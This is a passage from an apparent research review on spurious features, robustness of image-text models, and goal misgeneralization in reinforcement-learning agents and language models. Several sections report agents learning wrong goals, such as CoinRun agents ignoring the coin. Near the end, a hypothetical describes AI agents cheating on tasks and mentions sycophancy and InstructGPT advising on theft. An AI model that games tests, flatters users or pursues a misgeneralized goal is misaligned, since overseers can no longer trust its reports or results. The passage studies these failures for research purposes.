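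The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means that ranking the models by size also ranks them by accuracy, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
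| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Model size correlates with better recognition in general but barely predicts performance when there are two misleading cues. ImageNet accuracy is also a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27 with UrbanCars scores. Three models within 2 points of each other on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 percent on UrbanCars.

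Larger models often train on more data and use smaller patches, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of model size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes that shared a family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size. They found 11 such groups, which gave 26 pairs.

| Measure | Average change with the larger model (points) | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
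| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.6 | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.2 | 12 | 13 |

Accuracy rose and fell in almost equal numbers of pairs, with one tie, so the average change of −4.2 points is weak evidence that larger models are worse. Changes ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. Nine of the pairs come from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families trained on Google's WebLI data, and those average a loss of about 15 points. The other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. The pairs also overlap, because a group of four models produces six of them. Between the smallest and largest model in each group, accuracy rose in four groups, fell in six and stayed the same in one.

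The scores also do not change steadily with size. Four CLIP models trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 percent on UrbanCars, in order of increasing size. Nearly all the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests that each group has 125 images. If so, chance would move a score by 4 or 5 points, so the 24-point drop between the two smallest models is probably a real difference, but it may have little to do with size. For example, a model that tends to answer "country" for any reason will do badly on some group of urban cars.

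The wording of the prompts can cause such a lean. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 prompt templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, while the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. In the main analysis, image resolution also had a correlation of 0.19, which was statistically significant. The correlation with model size is weak with either set of prompts, but it isn't reliably zero.

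Their explanation is that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context agrees with the label. They support it by splitting the UrbanCars images into subgroups:

| UrbanCars images | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both agree with the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
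| Object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The benefit of size shrinks as the cues become more misleading. But the correlation is still slightly positive when both cues are misleading, so larger models weren't generally worse on those images.

### Does the survey favor data diversity?

Worst-group accuracy was more consistently related to data size than to model size, but data size doesn't measure diversity. The survey counts training examples, not how many backgrounds each kind of object appears on. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, recognized 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water but only 70.1 percent on land. CLIPpy, trained on 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background, though its training method was also different.

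Part of the correlation with data size may come from models that are weak at everything. CommonPool is an unfiltered collection of web data available in several sizes, and models trained on its smallest version have only 3.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet. On UrbanCars, average worst-group accuracy was 21.2 percent with 13 million examples, 40.7 percent with 128 million, 62.0 percent with 1 billion and 60.8 percent with 12.8 billion. More data stopped helping once the models could recognize cars reasonably well.

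Sarridis and colleagues also credit curation, meaning the filtering of web data for quality. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, while models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1 percent. They attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the two averages cover different kinds of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate curation. Other datasets don't show the same benefit. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 62.0 percent, the same as models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B averaged 49.7 percent, which is lower than the average for CommonCrawl-2.5B.

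Training on DataComp-1B was associated with much higher accuracy on ImageNet (77.3 against 54.0 percent) and on CelebA's worst group (81.1 against 52.7). Filtering for a better match between images and captions may help a model recognize objects without weakening the correlation between cars and their usual surroundings in the training data. Testing the effect of diversity would require varying that correlation while keeping the number and quality of the images the same.

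### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Larger models have looked better in tests with natural photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual ImageNet variants target the spurious features of ImageNet. They built the CounterAnimal test set to target those of CLIP's web data instead. They collected animal photographs from the wildlife observation site iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which a small CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Each animal has an "easy" background and a "hard" one. For example, the small model recognized 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but only 70.9 percent on grass.

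With the training data held fixed, larger models generally lost less accuracy going from easy to hard photographs. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the odds of a correct answer on hard backgrounds divided by the odds on easy ones.

| Model, from smaller to larger | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Odds, hard relative to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
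| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.42 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 0.42 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 0.48 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 0.40 |

The drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds shrank by nearly half from the smallest to the largest LAION-2B model. This matters in practice because the largest model recognizes 77 percent of the animals on hard backgrounds and the smallest only 53 percent. But the larger models were also more accurate on easy backgrounds, and accurate models usually lose fewer points under any shift. Measured in odds, the hard backgrounds lowered the performance of the large models almost as much as that of the small ones, and the larger OpenAI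 model did worse than the smaller one. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but most of the reduction still seems to come from better recognition in general.

Adding more data from a similar source helped little. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop for a ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while training on the carefully filtered DFN-2B reduced it to 14.4. ImageNet classifiers had smaller drops still, 10.0 points for a ViT-B/16, but the comparison favors them because the team used a CLIP model's errors to choose the test data, much as ResNet-50's errors were used to choose the images in ImageNet-A.

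CounterAnimal may also measure more than reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) found that masking the background barely changed the gap between easy and hard photographs for some large CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. An animal on an unusual background is often farther away or seen from another angle. A larger model may handle such photographs better without relying less on the background.

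*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared the accuracy of 89 models on images with and without each class's usual spurious features. The classes with large accuracy gaps were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Which classes have large gaps therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the model.

In *From What to How* (2025), Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues looked for spurious features inside CLIP. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many components, most of which are inactive for any one image. They then searched for images that matched the wrong class name because one component contributed far more than it normally does for that class. They found more than 220 failures, 57 of them due to spurious correlations. Others came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from text in the image.

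For each failure, Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a true image of the class scored higher than one of the misleading images. Larger CLIP models consistently separated the two better, possibly because they represent more distinctions. The largest model's components covered over 20 percent more distinct concepts than those of ViT-B/16. However, the largest model also had different training data, so its size may not be the cause. Comparing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 better isolates the effect of size because both trained on the same DataComp data. The team found the failures by examining ViT-B/16, so the test includes that model's mistakes but not any that only the larger models make.

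### Evidence from language models

Tests on language models cover much larger models but measure something slightly different. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer a question by reading a retrieved document. They altered each document without changing its meaning, such as by simplifying its style, reordering its sentences, converting it to HTML or adding a date. Their robustness rate is the share of questions on which the answer stays right or stays wrong after the change.

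In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of questions on which a model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong when a spurious feature changed generally rose with size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but fell between 32 billion and 72 billion for style, source and sentence order. At 72 billion parameters, it was 78.5 percent for style, 76.0 for source, 88.6 for sentence order, 92.5 for format and 95.0 for metadata such as dates. The largest model therefore still switched between right and wrong answers on up to a quarter of the questions.

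A model that answers wrongly both times counts as robust here, so the rate doesn't cleanly separate reliance on irrelevant features from general ability. The features also differ from the background behind a bird, because nothing in the experiment suggests that HTML predicted a particular answer in training. The test measures sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and a model could lose that sensitivity while keeping a shortcut that worked throughout training.

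Targeted training data had a larger effect than size. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on more than 30,000 examples that paired original and altered documents with the correct answer. Its robustness rate for style rose from 10.0 to 96.5 percent, well above the rate for the largest Qwen model. The starting figure is artificially low because the test consisted of cases that the same model had failed. On a second test with documents from the open web, the rate rose only from 87.5 to 88.5 percent, although another training method raised it to 94.5 percent.

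In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared more than 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other question sets, including ones about product reviews, news and medical articles. To isolate the effect of size, they looked at BERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on SQuAD, since the models within each family share an architecture and pretraining data. Size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness among these models.

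How a model was adapted to the task mattered more than its size. Models that received no task training, or only a few examples in the prompt, were well above the line for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 reduced their effective robustness. This agrees with the results on image models. Most of these shifts probably don't reverse any particular cue, so they show that size adds little robustness to a change of subject or source, but not whether it reduces reliance on a shortcut.

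### The training objective as a third factor

Size and data are not the only things that determine which features a model uses. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed what the model learns to predict. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given the label, p(x | y), and applies Bayes' rule:

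p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y).

The image classifiers use diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from a picture of a given class. To classify a picture, the classifier adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once for each possible class, and picks the class that gives the smallest error. The text classifier uses a language model trained on passages that began with a marker for the class, and it picks the class under which the text is most probable.

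The table compares them with ordinary classifiers. The shifted test is the worst group for the birds, hair color and comments; a new hospital for the tissue slides; and the worst region in later years for the satellite images.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, ID (%) | Ordinary classifier, shifted test (%) | Generative classifier, ID (%) | Generative classifier, shifted test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
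| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA hair color | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better than the ordinary classifiers on every shifted test, without any information about the spurious feature. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, both kinds of classifier followed the same trend between original and shifted accuracy, and the generative ones scored higher on both. On CelebA and the comments, the generative classifiers had higher shifted accuracy than that trend predicts. Rebalancing the classes in the training data worked nearly as well on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 68.9 percent.

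The image comparison is uneven because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 only 26 million. Li and colleagues also tried deeper networks, up to ResNet-152, and found no improvement on Waterbirds. But ResNet-152 is still several times smaller than the diffusion model, so this doesn't rule out an effect of model size. The experiment on comments is more convincing because both kinds of classifier had the same architecture and number of parameters. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7 percent with the ordinary objective and 61.4 percent with the generative one. The generative objective also lowered in-distribution accuracy, from 91.4 to 79.8 percent.

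Their explanation concerns what happens after a model learns the shortcut. An ordinary classifier that uses the spurious feature soon classifies most of the training examples correctly and confidently, so its loss on them is close to zero and they provide almost no signal for learning other features. A generative model must account for the whole input, and it can always make its description of an example more accurate. In the measurements on comments, the training signal from majority examples quickly faded for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

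The generative objective isn't always better. In a simulation by Li and colleagues where the core feature was very reliable, a linear generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after only 16 examples. When they made the core feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one, both in and out of distribution. The generative classifier favors whichever feature predicts the label most consistently, which may be the spurious one.

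CLIP's contrastive objective doesn't seem to offer similar protection. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each class appeared on its own background color 80 percent of the time. The contrastive objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the color.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement about image-text models, because Sarridis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested public CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. Moving from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 reduced the drop on CounterAnimal from 16.0 to 12.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 72.8 to 48.8 percent. The largest of these models, ViT-bigG/14, did best on CounterAnimal, CelebA and UrbanCars, but intermediate sizes did not help consistently.

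CounterAnimal uses natural photographs with one plausible but less common background and 1,000 possible answers, so a model that recognizes animals better will score higher even if it uses the background as much as before. UrbanCars, by contrast, has only two possible answers and combines two cues that can both point to the wrong one. Recognizing more kinds of object helps less there, and a slight bias toward one answer can greatly lower the score for a whole group.

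The choice of test examples probably also favors larger models. Wang and colleagues chose photographs on which a small CLIP model's accuracy varied, Dreyer and colleagues collected the failures of ViT-B/16, and Yang and colleagues kept questions that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had answered incorrectly. A model that differs from the one used for selection will tend to avoid some of that model's mistakes, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes overall. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the selecting model's architecture and dataset out of their analysis of size, but the largest models are also the least similar to the selecting model. A fairer test would include failures collected from models of every size.

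Sagawa and colleagues studied a different question from the other papers, because they trained their networks on the biased data until the networks fitted every example. The zero-shot models were never trained on CelebA or UrbanCars, so any biases they have come from web data, where most objects appear on many backgrounds. A large model trained on such data may see enough exceptions to spurious correlations to learn from them. Fine-tuning the same model on a narrow, biased dataset could recreate the conditions under which larger networks did worse.

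All the biased training sets in these experiments contained some examples in which the spurious feature did not match the label. Without such exceptions, a network that used the spurious feature would have none to memorize. By the reasoning of Sagawa and colleagues, a large network should then favor the spurious feature whenever it is less noisy than the core feature. Upweighting or discarding examples could not help, because the spurious feature would match the label in every training example.

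## Do size and data diversity change which goal an agent learns?

An agent, like a classifier, can train on data in which a shortcut never fails. Langosco and colleagues trained agents this way in CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles where only touching the coin earns points. The coin was at the far right of all 100,000 training levels, and the agents learned to run to the end instead of going for the coin.

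More levels of the same kind did not help. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as in the original, and used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents also ran to the end.

### Moving the coin during training

To find out how much variety would correct this, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of levels that had the coin in a random place. They counted how often each agent reached the end without the coin, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Agents missed the coin far less often when its position was random in only 2 percent of training levels, and larger shares helped more.

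Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could be instead of how often it moved. Agents trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level. This small increase in data diversity fixed a fault that had persisted after a thousandfold increase in data quantity.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, and both teams measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed slightly fewer coins than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had a weak effect on them. Shah and colleagues found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins, which suggests that their agents collected coins only by accident.

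When the agents ignored the coin, they might have been heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs where it reached the wall, the agent kept going right.

The agent also had a second part, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. In a typical run, its prediction peaked just before the wall and then fell as the agent ran past it. The two parts had learned different shortcuts from the same rewards, so even if the critic learned the right goal, the agent would not be guaranteed to pursue it.

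Training had to be more varied in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

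Sometimes the missing variety is less obvious than the position of an object. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world where apples earn points, monsters cost points, and shields protect the agent but earn nothing themselves. In 25-step episodes, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was usually a good idea. Agents trained on these short episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests even after they had destroyed the monsters, and they got fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, so the short-episode agents didn't lack training.

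Levels that distinguish between possible goals may help even without rewards. *CoinRun* describes an agent that continued to learn on levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward information there. Using an algorithm designed for this situation, the agent learned to go for the coin.

### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

Developers could fix the problem easily if 2 percent of levels were always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which ordinary training fails. They built three maze games, each with an intended goal and a spurious one.

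| Game | Intended goal | Spurious goal | Typical distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | Ten keys and only three chests |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with additional runs at 0 and 100 percent. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mixture, and the test levels came from the generator of distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, the agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough. The necessary share therefore depends on the game, and the 2 percent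 that worked in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

Ordinary training can fail because it tries to maximize average reward, and rare levels hardly affect the average. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels, and scale the rewards so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the spurious goal gets the best possible reward on all the other levels, so its average is at most α below the best possible average. Real training rarely finds the very best agent. If it stops within ε of the best average, then it can end with this agent whenever

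α ≤ ε.

Suppose that 1 percent of levels are distinguishing and that a perfect agent would score 1 on every level. An agent that scores 0 on the distinguishing levels and 1 on the rest averages 0.99. An agent that always goes for the cheese but fails in 2 percent of mazes averages 0.98, so the agent with the wrong goal has the higher average reward. The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent, and whether it does depends on which solutions the network and the training algorithm tend to produce.

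Training for longer should reduce ε, and it helped a little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training on Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, further training brought less and less improvement.

The results also depended on how easy the spurious goal was to detect. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input was a stack of grids. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which the team chose to produce clearer failures. With one grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The 1 percent threshold therefore comes from a version of the game that the team designed to favor the wrong goal.

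### Choosing levels by regret

A developer who knows the spurious goal can simply add distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a method that would find them without that knowledge. They used regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward that the agent gets. If V(π, θ) is the average reward of an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions) on level θ, then

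regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

An agent that always runs to the corner has close to zero regret on a level with the cheese in the corner. On a level with the cheese elsewhere, a good agent might score 0.9 while this one scores 0, so its regret is 0.9. A program that favors high-regret levels will choose more levels like this until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

In theory, this removes the problem that rare levels hardly affect the average. If training finds an agent whose regret is at most ε on every level it could meet, then its average regret is at most ε on any mixture of those levels, however common the distinguishing ones become after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for games in which the agent can see the whole level. The guarantee can be weaker when part of the level is hidden.

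Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well, because in some mazes walls block the way to the cheese. These impossible mazes have the lowest possible reward but no regret, since no agent could do better. When the team selected levels by low reward in Cheese in the Corner, impossible mazes made up about 80 percent of the selection for most training mixtures, and the resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

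The team tested two methods of selecting levels by regret. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

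Both methods usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than random selection would, and both could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal when these levels were too rare for ordinary training to do so. In Cheese in the Corner, both succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL was given the exact regret of each level, it was highly robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

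The team computed exact regret with an algorithm that solves each maze, which would be impossible for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current reward from the highest reward it has ever achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare on that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high reward by chance and the estimated regret was too low.

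Selecting levels also can't help if the original mixture contains no distinguishing levels. In that case, the methods failed unless their changes to levels could create some. When ACCEL could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, it kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even without any distinguishing levels in the original mixture. Someone still had to decide that the cheese's position could vary and supply the correct reward when it did. Some of the better agents still failed when the cheese was in certain places.

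### Wrong goal or too little skill?

A low score on distinguishing levels could just mean that an agent is bad at mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for this by testing the agents on ordinary levels, where almost all of them scored well. The exceptions were the agents in Keys and Chests that had trained only on distinguishing levels and had never seen a level with many chests and few keys.

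They also rescored the agents' behavior on distinguishing levels by the spurious goal instead of the intended one. An agent got a point for reaching the corner or the dish, although it had never received such points in training. The agents that scored poorly on the intended goal scored well on the spurious one, so they could still find their way through these mazes. For Keys and Chests, the team counted the keys the agents carried. A level with three chests requires at most three keys, so carrying more suggests an agent is collecting keys for their own sake.

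Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal test, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of path τ averaged over agents that each pursue some goal, and let p_dev(τ) be its probability averaged over simple fixed rules for reacting to what is nearby. An agent has learned the wrong goal if it gets little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The test was tried on paths constructed in a small grid. When the goal had moved and the path led efficiently to its old location, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent with a goal had produced the path. For a path that wandered at random after the starting point moved, the probability was 6.7 percent. The test separates wrong goals from poor skills in this simple case, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and someone has to choose which goals to consider.

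### Larger networks and scores on new levels

The experiments on CoinRun and the mazes varied the training levels, not the size of the network. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and compared a network with versions two and four times as wide, which had about 4 and 16 times as many parameters. After training on 500 levels of each game, the larger networks scored higher on new levels. They also learned faster in separate tests with an unlimited supply of levels. A smaller network of an older design almost completely failed to learn.

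Training on more levels also helped agents generalize to new ones. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

These results show that larger networks and more levels make agents more skilful, but not which goal the agents learned. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, which in standard CoinRun always puts the coin at the end. An agent therefore earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ten times as many levels as were needed to close the gap between training and test performance, and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

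Scores on levels with a moved coin can also mislead. In the invented example below, both agents run right and ignore the coin. The small agent survives 60 percent of levels and the large one survives 90 percent. The moved coin happens to lie in the agent's path in 40 percent of the runs the agent survives. For simplicity, the example leaves out coins that an agent touches before dying.

| Invented agent | Gets coin, ordinary levels (%) | Gets coin, moved coin (%) | Misses moved coin and reaches the end (%) |
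|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Large network | 90 | 36 | 54 |

Both agents get a moved coin in 40 percent of the runs they survive. The large agent survives more often, so it runs past the coin more often, but it also collects more coins on both kinds of level, and this higher reward makes it look more robust. A fair test of size has to adjust for skill, much as effective robustness adjusts for a classifier's ID accuracy. It could count only the runs each agent survives, as here, or compare each agent with its own invisible-coin baseline.

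Diversity can affect skill and goals differently too. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent needs fairly varied training before it can competently pursue a wrong goal. An agent that sees only a few levels may memorize sequences of moves and then fail at everything when the level changes. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents became competent at the first several but did badly when the levels came in random order. An agent trained on varied layouts learns to get through new levels, but it learns that the coin matters only if the coin's position also varies.

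### Driving and robot data

Researchers have also varied the training data in more realistic tasks. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained driving policies in a simulator built from recordings of real roads. The policies steered from camera images, and a run succeeded if it lasted 200 simulator steps without being cut short, for example by a crash. The tests changed the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, one at a time or in combination.

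The table shows the average success of one type of network in new conditions after training on different recordings.

| Training condition (rural, daytime) | Training recordings | Average success in new conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn, dry | 1 | 51.5 |
| Spring, dry | 5 | 45.4 |
| Winter, snow | 5 | 50.9 |
| Summer, dry | 5 | 52.4 |
| Summer, dry | 14 | 57.2 |

Mallak and Maalouf report that going from 5 to 14 recordings improved success by 11.8 points, but the 5 were recorded in spring and the 14 in summer, so this figure combines the effects of quantity and season. Increasing the number of recordings with the season held fixed improved success by 4.8 points. Switching from spring to summer with 5 recordings improved it by 7 points.

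Adding another condition to the training data helped with some unfamiliar scenes. One policy, which used features from a pretrained image-and-language model, had trained only on rural summer days. It succeeded in 60.6 percent of runs on city streets in daytime. After the team added rural summer nights to its training, but still no city scenes, it succeeded in 70.1 percent. Its success rate on rural summer days fell slightly, from 100 to 98.3 percent, and its rate in a rainy city fell from 80.7 to 78.7 percent.

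Pretraining had a larger effect than either change. Feeding the policy features from large pretrained image models, instead of training everything from scratch, raised average success from 57.2 percent to between 84.0 and 88.5 percent. Those models add both parameters and a great deal of varied data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. It also can't show whether the policies learned a different goal. The tests did not put the intended goal in conflict with a spurious one, so a car that left the road at night may have just failed to detect the road.

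Success on tests of generalization to goals is more relevant to this question. *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds simulated rooms and records robots completing tasks in them. Adding these recordings to a robot policy's training raised its overall success in a different simulator from 77.2 to 89.4 percent. The gain was almost 32 percentage points on tests of generalization to goals but only about 6 on tests of spatial changes.

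The large gain on goals suggests that varied tasks help a robot do what a new situation requires. But the added data had more examples as well as new objects, rooms, starting positions and wordings of instructions, and the experiment did not separate their effects. The success rates also don't show whether a robot failed because it did a familiar task instead of the right one, or because it attempted the right task and dropped the object. Only the first would be goal misgeneralization.

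A policy can also fail on a new goal because its predictions are wrong. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict the result of each possible action so that a planner can choose one. It trained the models on recordings of experts pursuing one goal and tested them with another. In one pair of tasks, the experts pushed a block to a target, and the new goal was to move around while avoiding the block.

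The experts nearly always moved toward the block when they were far from it. If π(a | s) is the probability that an expert takes action a in state s, a model can fit the recordings fairly well by ignoring the action and predicting the average result of what experts do:

P(next state | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(next state | s, a).

(The sum becomes an integral when actions are continuous.) Such a model is accurate on the experts' recordings but useless for avoiding the block, because it predicts movement toward the block whichever action the planner evaluates. An observer might conclude that the system had kept its old goal, when the planner had the new goal but a bad model of the world.

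Nam and colleagues made eight such changes of goal, using only states and actions that had each appeared in training. Five kinds of world model consistently showed failures. Giving models the exact positions of objects instead of images did not solve the problem, so poor vision was not the only cause. These results support training on varied combinations of states and actions, but the failures were in the models' predictions.

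### Language models

Wrong goals can also appear in language models without further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten examples. In each one, a computer evaluated an expression with two unknowns by asking the user for their values and then giving the answer. Gopher did this correctly for expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked the user for the value of 6 before answering.

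Gopher was prompted to give the answer once it knew all the values, but every example included at least one question, so the rule "ask something, then answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did. An example with no unknown values would have distinguished the two rules. Gopher's size did not prevent it from asking questions when it already knew all the values, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether a smaller or larger one would make this mistake more often.

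When a model trained to be helpful misbehaves, it is often unclear whether it learned the wrong goal or its training rewarded the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" earned as much reward as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If they rewarded answers like this one, the model learned the behavior that was rewarded, and the example isn't goal misgeneralization.

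Suppose that in a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, one company's largest model cheats in 1 percent of runs. A second company's smallest model cheats in 60 percent, and a larger model from the same company cheats in 8 percent.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of size, because commercial models also differ in their pretraining data, the tasks on which developers trained them afterwards, how carefully developers penalized cheating on those tasks, and how much they did to correct it. Even two models from one company can differ in all these ways. If a larger model cheats less, that may be because its developer trained it on more situations in which cheating lost points, which is a difference in data. To isolate size, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes from one family, all given the same training after pretraining. The same applies to comparisons of sycophancy,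 which is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true.

We also can't tell from cheating rates which goal an agent learned, just as we can't from InstructGPT's answer. An agent may cheat because cheating earned reward in training, or because it learned a goal such as "make the tests pass" on tasks where only honest work could make them pass. Adding tasks that distinguish honest work from passing tests would help in the second case, but in the first, more tasks would help only if the developer also corrected the reward.

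## Should a larger model be expected to drop a spurious goal?

Making a model larger doesn't change what its training rewards. If the intended goal and a spurious one earn the same reward on every training input, which one the model learns depends on its inductive biases. A larger model may have different biases, and they may be better ones, but expecting this requires evidence about the biases themselves, which better scores on new levels don't provide.

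### Two features that always agree

Suppose an agent must decide whether to follow a path. A path may or may not have a coin on it, and it may or may not lead to the end of the level, which makes four kinds of path. A rule specifies whether the agent follows each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

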